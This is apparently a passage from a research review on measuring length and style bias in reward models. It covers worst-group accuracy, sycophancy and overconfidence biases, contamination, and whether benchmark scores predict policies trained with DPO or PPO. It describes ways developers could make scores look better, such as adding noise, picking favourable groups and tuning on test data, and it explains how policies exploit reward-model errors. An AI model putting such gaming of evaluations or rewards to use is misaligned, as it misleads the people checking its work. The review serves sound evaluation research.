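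The best check for a reversed shortcut is the signed gap on at least two benchmarks. A correction fitted to pooled answers also needs testing on several answers to the same prompt, because developers use reward models to choose among such answers.

### Scoring at chance

A program that assigns random scores gets about 50% accuracy in every group. This is higher than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's 46.6% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, even though Skywork got 74.7% of the Normal pairs right. Skywork's accuracy on Hard pairs was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. A leaderboard based on worst-group accuracy would have placed the random program above 13 of the top 20 reward models.

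(The scores do have to be random. Under the usual rule, the preferred answer must score strictly higher, so a program that gave every answer the same number would get 0%.)

A developer could exploit this without discarding the model, by adding noise to its scores. In the bonus model, noise that gives the score differences an extra standard deviation of $\tau$ changes the two accuracies to

$$A_a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+b}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right), \qquad A_c = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-b}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

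Both accuracies move toward 50%, which raises accuracy on conflicting pairs if it started below 50%. With $\tau = 3$, Skywork's Hard accuracy would rise from 46.6% to 48.9%, while its Normal accuracy would fall from 74.7% to 58.3%. Its signed gap would shrink from 42 points to 16. Nobody is known to have done this on purpose, but undertraining a reward model could have a similar effect.

A reward model can have a small gap between groups because it does poorly on all of them. The DeBERTa model was right on 49.5% of the mathematics pairs with similar lengths and 83.7% of those with an expanded correct solution. After Fein and colleagues removed its length bias, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%. The gap had almost vanished, but the model no longer showed any sign of recognising correct solutions, since guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

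Accuracy on matched pairs exposes both kinds of model, as long as the report also gives the score from guessing. On most of RewardBench 2, that score is 25%, not 50%.

### Fixing only the named attributes

A benchmark that splits pairs by length gives developers a reason to reduce length bias but not other biases. *One Bias After Another*, which Fein and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, shows how much bias can remain. They tested the DeBERTa model, three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. All but DeBERTa were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

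Two known biases besides length were still present:

- Overconfidence: adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, one Skywork model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a blunt wrong answer less than 1% of the time.
- Sycophancy: when the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models went along with it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

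The researchers also report two biases that they believe are new for reward models. Accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. Rewards also correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing, compared with nine other models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This preference could partly reflect quality, because the test did not hold content fixed.

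Their correction works inside the reward model. For length, they take the network's final internal state $h$ for many verbose and many concise correct answers, average each set and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity. They then remove this direction from every answer's state:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the state, $r = w \cdot h$, the corrected reward is $r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. When the model rewards the direction $p$, the correction subtracts more from answers whose states point further along it. If the model penalises verbosity, $w \cdot p$ is negative and the correction adds reward instead, so the same method can correct both the DeBERTa model and the newer models with the opposite bias.

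For the four newer models, the loss from expanding the correct solution shrank to between 3 and 6.4 points. The accuracy loss from hedging fell to less than 2 points for every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is within a 5-point margin, but that margin is as wide as the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

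The length correction also worked for choosing among 64 answers to the same mathematics question, reducing the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so the method may need new examples for each kind of task.

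Removing a direction worked less well on position and failed on sycophancy. On mathematics questions, removing an "agreement" direction raised the Allen Institute model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%, and lowered its acceptance of correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 96.3% to 27.6%. Agreeing with the user and recognising a correct answer seem to share a direction, so removing one damages the other. The researchers also found no simple correction for the preference for particular writing styles.

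A developer could apply the length correction and publish a small length gap while leaving the sycophancy unchanged. The score would be accurate, but it would cover just length. Only a test on attributes the developer did not target can show whether the model has improved more generally.

### Choosing the groups and the threshold

A developer could make a reward model look good by choosing which groups or thresholds to report. On RewardBench, FsfairX has a signed gap of −3 points for word overlap with the prompt and about +20 for exclamation marks, so someone who reported only word overlap could present it as nearly unbiased. There seems to be no documented case of a developer doing this, but such a case would be hard to spot because the evidence would be in unpublished results.

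Developers can choose thresholds just as freely. Huang and colleagues found that about 60% of RewardBench pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters. A developer who counted those pairs as tied in length would put most of the benchmark in the matched group and could present the rest as "clear" cases.

Trying many splits and reporting the best one can also make a gap look smaller by chance. Suppose a reward model has a true gap of 10 points on each of ten attributes, with 100 pairs in every group and accuracy around 80%. Each measured gap has a standard error of almost 6 points. If the ten errors are independent, the lowest measured gap will average about 1 point. An honest researcher can understate the gap in the same way by trying ten definitions of "formatting" and keeping the one that "works", though the effect is smaller if the definitions overlap.

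Fixing the groups and thresholds before scoring prevents this. Publishing the reward for every answer also helps, because others can then split the pairs differently. Huang and colleagues tested their correction on 33 reward models without running the models again, using scores that RewardBench's maintainers had published.

### Tuning on the test groups

The strength of a length correction is an obvious thing to tune. Huang and colleagues multiply the correction by a constant $\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1$ subtracts exactly the estimated bias. They tried values from 0.6 to 1.5 on RewardBench, and 1.4 gave the best average gain.

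Always picking the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its Chat Hard subset. A mild preference for short answers therefore raises a reward model's score on RewardBench, just as a mild preference for long answers raises its score on Arena votes. Tuning $\gamma$ to RewardBench would build the preference for short answers into the model.

In this case the benefit was small. The average gain rose from 2.93 to 3.14 points, while the largest loss for any one reward model grew from 1 point to 3. Huang and colleagues rightly kept $\gamma = 1$ for their main results and published the other values separately.

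Shinoda and colleagues had more settings to choose, because their method neutralises neurons that track five surface features and the number of neurons to change is set separately for each feature. Seven options per feature gave 16,807 combinations. They tried 100 of these on a sample of 500 RewardBench pairs, then tested on the other pairs. The two sets don't overlap, but they come from the same benchmark and share its quirks. On RM-Bench, the tuned method raised GRM's Hard accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered FsfairX's by 0.8. They also compared several ways to neutralise the neurons and kept the one that did best on reward model benchmarks, so test results may have influenced this choice.

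A second benchmark built by a different method is a better test than held-out pairs from the first benchmark. It also helps to know how many versions the developer tried.

### Training on the benchmark's recipe or its prompts

Someone who knows how a benchmark's pairs were made can make thousands of similar pairs to train on. The nearest documented case is the set of 81,973 pairs used to train the first Skywork reward models, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). About 8,500 come from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors. RM-Bench's conflicting pairs are similar. Another 6,709 pairs follow the same rule as RM-Bench's safety pairs, in which the better answer refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones.

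This can't have been an attempt to game RM-Bench, since the Skywork data came out the month before. The results are also mixed. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the best safety accuracy of the 20 on the leaderboard (95.7%), but the other 19 all scored at least 78.9%. Even with the OffsetBias pairs, the model's Hard accuracy was below 50%.

Training on conflicting pairs is also a standard remedy for a shortcut, so using a similar recipe isn't evidence of gaming. To distinguish gaming from a real improvement, an evaluator can check whether the gain also appears on pairs from other sources, such as real votes in which people chose the shorter and plainer answer.

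The same Skywork dataset also overlapped with RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that some of its top reward models had trained on overlapping data. He called the overlap unintentional. The overlapping prompts were generated with Magpie, not copied from the benchmark. Magpie gives a language model an empty chat template so that the model writes the user's question itself. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a critique of how developers test reward models trained on public data, quotes Lambert's explanation that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts and Llama then reproduced them.

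The Skywork developers released a second version without the overlapping pairs. *Skywork-Reward* reports higher RewardBench scores after the removal. The overlap therefore probably contributed little to the original ranking, perhaps because training on a prompt doesn't necessarily mean training on the benchmark's answers to it.

If a model has memorised the verdicts for some pairs, its worst-group accuracy rises more than its aggregate accuracy. When it knows the right verdict for the same share $c$ of pairs in every group, each accuracy $A$ becomes $c + (1-c)A$, so the lowest accuracy gains the most and the signed gap shrinks by a factor of $1-c$. If Model A from the earlier example had memorised a fifth of the pairs, its accuracy would rise from 85% to 88% on aligned pairs and from 35% to 48% on conflicting ones. The gap would fall from 50 to 40 points, and contamination would make the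 model look less length-biased.

Developers usually look for overlap by searching for shared runs of words. *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s developers removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. This filter can miss short prompts, and many of RM-Bench's safety prompts probably have fewer than 13 words, since they average 13 tokens. The developers searched again, this time covering the answers and using runs as short as five words, and found no further real contamination.

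Word matching still misses paraphrases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, mentions models trained on math problems with the same wording as the benchmark but different numbers. It describes checking for contamination without access to the training data by altering the benchmark questions slightly and seeing whether accuracy drops. For a reward model, both answers would need rewriting to fit the new question.

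A benchmark with new answers may still overlap with a reward model's training data if its prompts are reused. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues took prompts from public collections such as AlpacaEval and XSTest, which RewardBench also uses. *RewardBench* (2024) listed training on AlpacaEval data as a possible source of contamination. The benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) leaves out reward models known to have trained on similar data, but this depends on developers disclosing their training data.

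### A reporting standard

These cases suggest five things that a report on a reward model should include.

Reporting every group's accuracy and number of pairs reveals drops that don't show in the mean or the minimum, such as FsfairX's fall from 88% to 60% on Easy pairs. The counts show which accuracies are too noisy to use, and a complete list makes it harder to leave out an awkward group. The list should include matched pairs and groups too small to measure. It still can't reveal a weakness in a group that nobody defined, or show whether one group simply has harder pairs.

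The **signed gap for each attribute** distinguishes the corrected FsfairX from a model with a smaller version of the original bias, because the two gaps have opposite signs. But noise shrinks the gap. Opposite biases in different domains can also cancel, so the gap needs to be reported separately for each domain.

**Accuracy on matched pairs** would expose random scores and the corrected DeBERTa model. It does not measure how a model behaves when style and quality conflict, and pairs matched on length may still differ in formatting or tone. A model that has memorised the benchmark will also do well on matched pairs.

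**Trivial baselines.** For each domain, the report should give the scores from guessing, always picking the longer answer, and always picking the shorter one. Picking the shorter answer scores 90% on Chat Hard, which shows why that baseline is needed. Single rules can miss a shortcut that combines several features, so a small classifier trained only on length and counts of features such as lists and bold text would be a stronger baseline. The classifier would need separate training pairs, and it could only use the features someone chose to include.

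**Results on attributes kept secret until scoring.** An outside tester would choose some attributes and thresholds before the developer submits a final model and reveal them only afterward. This is the only item that directly tests whether the developer fixed more than the named attributes. To prove that the groups were chosen beforehand, the tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the code that defines them, then release the code after scoring.

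Keeping the test attributes secret also has drawbacks. Each attribute can be used only once, because the next model's developers will know about it. Developers who can submit many versions may learn about the hidden groups from the scores alone, so the tester has to limit submissions. A secret attribute may also be something people reasonably value, and nobody outside the test can object until the scores are public.

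## Whether group scores predict the trained language model

The usual argument for worst-group accuracy is that a policy learns to produce whatever earns a high reward, including answers that the reward model overrates. If such answers are rare in the test set, they barely affect aggregate accuracy, but training can make them common. Frick and colleagues similarly argue that a language model can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

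A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. When training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 2% of the starting policy's answers are padded, and that the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than the other answers, which all get the same reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a padded answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and their share grows from 2% to 75%. Keeping the best of 16 samples would raise the share to 28%, the chance that at least one of the 16 is padded.

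Group accuracy measures this danger only indirectly. A reward model can fail on a conflicting pair by overrating the long wrong answer or by underrating the short right one, and the policy can exploit only the first mistake. The policy also has to produce such answers before training can reinforce them. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether worst-group accuracy predicts the trained policy's behavior.

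### Nine reward models and one policy

In the most direct experiment, from September 2024, Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Nine reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer was labeled preferred and an answer of random rank was labeled rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used to select the pairs. Over six days, Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

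The table gives each policy's Arena score, which comes from a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. The third column gives that score adjusted for length and Markdown. The last two columns summarise the reward model's accuracy on six overlapping categories of Arena pairs: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics and pairs with similar answers.

| Reward model | Arena score | Style-controlled score | Mean of six categories | Lowest category |
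|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1209 | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1203 | 64.3% | 62.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1201 | 61.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1197 | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1185 | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| *Starting policy* | 1178 | 1177 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1171 | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1170 | 56.3% | 55.8% |
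| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1170 | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1170 | 59.6% | 57.7% |

The first policy scored 44 points above the last, so it would win about 56% of votes against it. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, so the order of the last four policies is uncertain. None of the reward models used to train those four measurably improved on the starting policy.

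Frick and colleagues then asked which summary of the six categories best predicted the Arena scores. They rescaled each category to the same mean and spread across reward models, and tried every quantile from the lowest category to the highest. Low quantiles predicted the scores better than high ones for nearly every metric, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. Because of the rescaling, low quantiles reflect the categories where a reward model is weakest compared with other reward models, which aren't necessarily those where its accuracy is lowest.

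The correlations below are calculated here from the paper's published scores, without rescaling:

| Accuracy used as the predictor | Correlation with Arena score | With style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Mean of six categories | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Lowest of six categories | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Highest of six categories | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| "Shorter won" pairs | −0.36 | −0.37 |

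The lowest category score predicts the trained language model's performance slightly better than the mean score does, in line with the published result. Much of the difference comes from two reward models, InternLM2-20B and Nemotron, which both produced weak policies. Their lowest category scores are about 2 points below their means, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 points for the other reward models.

However, the categories describe topic, difficulty and similarity, not length. Grouping by length gives a very different result. Accuracy on "shorter won" pairs, where the preferred answer was apparently shorter, correlates negatively with the Arena score. Every reward model except Nemotron is also less accurate on these pairs than on the other length group. Nemotron has the highest accuracy of the nine on these pairs, and its policy finished last.

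Nine reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval for the correlation with overall accuracy runs from 0.09 to 0.93, and the interval for "shorter won" runs from −0.82 to 0.40. The "shorter won" correlation is −0.13 without Nemotron and becomes positive, at +0.34, when InternLM2-7B is also removed. The results therefore show only that accuracy on conflicting pairs failed to predict this outcome, not that it is bad for a policy. The peak of 0.80 may also be too high, because it is the best of many combinations of metric and quantile.

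### Why the length groups failed to predict the votes

Arena voters' taste for long answers probably isn't the main reason that "shorter won" accuracy correlates with the policies' Arena scores. If voters like long answers, a reward model that favors them could train a more popular policy, but adjusting the scores for length and formatting should then have changed the ranking a lot. With that adjustment, which may be imperfect, the gap between the best and worst policies shrank only from 44 points to 39, and the correlation with "shorter won" accuracy hardly changed.

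The "shorter won" pairs also have weaknesses. Seven of the nine reward models score between 52% and 57% on them, so there is little variation to predict from. If longer answers are usually better, voting mistakes also tend to be concentrated in this group. Finally, the pairs compare answers from different chatbots, while the training data came from 16 answers by a single policy, which were probably more alike in style.

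The training method also matters, because Llama wrote all the answers before training began. The policy could learn from errors among those 16 answers, but it couldn't drift toward new kinds of answer and have the reward model score them. The argument for using the weakest group's score is mostly about such drift, so DPO on a fixed set of answers tests it only weakly. Frick and colleagues warn that other metrics may be better for methods with more risk of over-optimisation.

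How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the benchmark had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it, which makes it less surprising that a sensible-looking score failed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B nearly reproduced the human ranking of the chatbots, yet its policy was no better than the starting one. Among these reward models, RewardBench scores were even negatively correlated with policy quality.

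### RM-Bench and four trained policies

Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench, which crosses style with correctness, predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. The matching policies were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model scores new answers that the policy writes during training. This setup is closer to the one the worst-group argument describes.

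In a comparison of style, Liu and colleagues measured how much each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat benchmark, fell after an adjustment for length and Markdown. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose scores fell less. This is the hoped-for link between accuracy on a conflicting group and the trained policy's behavior, but it is based on four data points.

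The other comparison used mathematics, programming and safety tasks. The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each combination of reward model and kind of task. Each reward model supplies three of the points, so they aren't independent, and even 0.07 is probably too low. The difference between 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

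Liu and colleagues used Normal accuracy (matched pairs) as the predictor for programming but Hard accuracy (conflicting pairs) for mathematics and safety, so the comparison also isn't a pure test of the worst group.

### Choosing answers and training on them

The larger experiments in RewardBench 2 show that how well scores predict the trained language model depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models on choosing answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model without preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The average correctness of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best predictor, while Focus and Ties were weaker.

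They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO and averaged its results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
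| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the table was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models are separate branches of the same base model, so the mismatch between reward model and policy is smaller here than many that a developer might create by downloading the top reward model from a leaderboard. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the top model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage instead.

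Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score was not a useful predictor of the PPO result. The correlation between the two is −0.26, again calculated here from the published scores. Adding the three deliberately bad reward models raises the correlation to 0.88. A benchmark can thus correlate highly with PPO results because it separates broken reward models from working ones, even if it can't rank the working ones.

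RM-Bench did no better on the same nine reward models: its average score had a correlation of −0.32 with the PPO result. That average weights Easy, Normal and Hard pairs equally, so it already limits how much a reward model can gain by favouring elaborate answers. But the nine policies differ by only 1.2 points, so there is almost no difference to predict. Malik and colleagues also report only the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which would usually hide the damage if a policy later began to exploit a weakness.

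### Changing the bias before training

Reward models from different developers differ in many ways besides length bias. The alignment experiments by Shinoda and colleagues are therefore useful because they compare each reward model before and after a correction. They used FsfairX and GRM to label answers from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then trained both language models on the resulting pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

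Each cell gives the win rate (in percent) with the original reward model, then with the fixed length penalty, then with the regression correction:

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GRM | 37.5 / 44.5 / 39.8 | 47.5 / 40.2 / 47.6 |
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 37.8 / 44.0 / 43.1 | 49.7 / 46.9 / 47.1 |
| Gemma 2, GRM | 58.8 / 61.5 / 59.9 | 57.2 / 50.0 / 55.6 |
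| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 55.3 / 61.0 / 60.6 | 58.6 / 54.6 / 51.3 |

The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate and lowered the raw rate in all four settings, by about 5 points each on average. The regression correction also raised the length-controlled rate in all four settings, and it lowered the raw rate in three. Whether the penalty improved the policy depends on whether the judge's preference for longer answers is a bias or a fair assessment of their quality.

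Worst-group accuracy has the same problem. Shinoda and colleagues tested nine reward models, including corrected versions, on RM-Bench and used each to train both language models. The lowest of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores correlates with the length-controlled win rate at 0.33 for Llama and 0.46 for Gemma, but with the raw win rate at −0.17 and −0.37. These correlations were calculated for this report, and they are rough because the nine reward models are variants of only three. Still, they suggest that whether a group score seems to predict the trained model's performance can depend on which win rate is used.

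Average benchmark accuracy didn't reliably predict the trained policy's win rate either. The 70-billion-parameter INF had the best average on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, but policies trained with several versions of the two smaller reward models had higher length-controlled win rates. For example, Llama reached 41.9% when trained with GRM and the neuron intervention, compared with 40.6% with INF.

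The neuron intervention also shows that a group score may be a poor predictor of how the trained language model performs. The intervention lowered FsfairX's Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 0.8 points, yet both win rates rose for both policies. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a language model repeats common falsehoods, it helped in three of four settings, by at most 1 point. The policies therefore seem to have improved slightly in content as well as style, though differences this small could be noise.

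Shinoda and colleagues report how often each reward model preferred the longer answer when labelling the training pairs, and this share predicted the length of the trained model's answers better than the signed gap on RM-Bench did. Across the nine versions, the share's correlation with average answer length was 0.98 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma, compared with 0.36 and 0.56 for the signed gap. GRM with the length penalty explains part of the difference. It still favoured elaborate answers by 33 points on RM-Bench, but it chose the longer answer in only 26% of the training pairs, and Llama's answers became 28% shorter than with the original GRM. A developer who wants to know how a reward model will change the length of a policy's answers can learn more by checking how often it prefers the longer of the policy's own answers than by running a benchmark, and this check needs no preference labels.

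Correcting for length can also shift other attributes. On a set of test questions, Gemma averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with the original GRM and 0.66 with the length penalty.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have selected reward models by worst-group accuracy, trained a policy on each, and compared the results with selection by aggregate accuracy. Such a study would need about 29 reward models, all suited to the same policy, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. With nine models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the same chance of detection.

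### Errors that help training

Even a perfect measurement of every group would leave a deeper problem, because some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest case, each answer $y$ has an adjustable score $z_y$, and a higher score makes the answer more probable. Training changes it at the rate

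$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward. An answer gains only if its reward is above average, and a rare answer gains slowly however good it is.

Suppose that a policy gives one of three answers. The table shows how fast training changes each score at the start, first with accurate rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0:

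| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with accurate rewards | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 59% | 0 | −0.148 | −0.006 |
| Mediocre | 40% | 0.6 | +0.140 | −0.004 |
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |

With accurate rewards, the policy improves quickly at first by moving from bad answers to mediocre ones. But the best answer loses probability to the mediocre one, and once nearly every answer is mediocre, the average reward is close to 0.6 and progress almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. With the error, only the best answer gains probability. The policy improves more slowly at first but does not stall.

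Scoring a mediocre answer no higher than a bad one can help training, but accuracy counts it as a failure. Giving a bad answer a mediocre reward can be harmful, because the policy can stall on that answer even when the reward is too low for the policy to favor it in the end.

Other errors make little difference. Training usually doesn't move the policy toward an answer that scores below the starting policy's average, so that answer's exact reward matters little. Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives also have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. A reward model could therefore have very low accuracy on a conflicting group without harming a policy that hardly ever writes answers from that group. The calculation with padded answers leaves this out because it describes the best possible policy, not how long training takes to reach it.

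The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, so they can't show how common each kind of error is in practice. Shang and colleagues therefore also tested versions of ranking accuracy that account for the harm of each error. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen language models, these versions typically predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. Because harm depends on what the starting policy tends to write, the appropriate score for a reward model can differ between policies, and a single leaderboard ranking can't show these differences.
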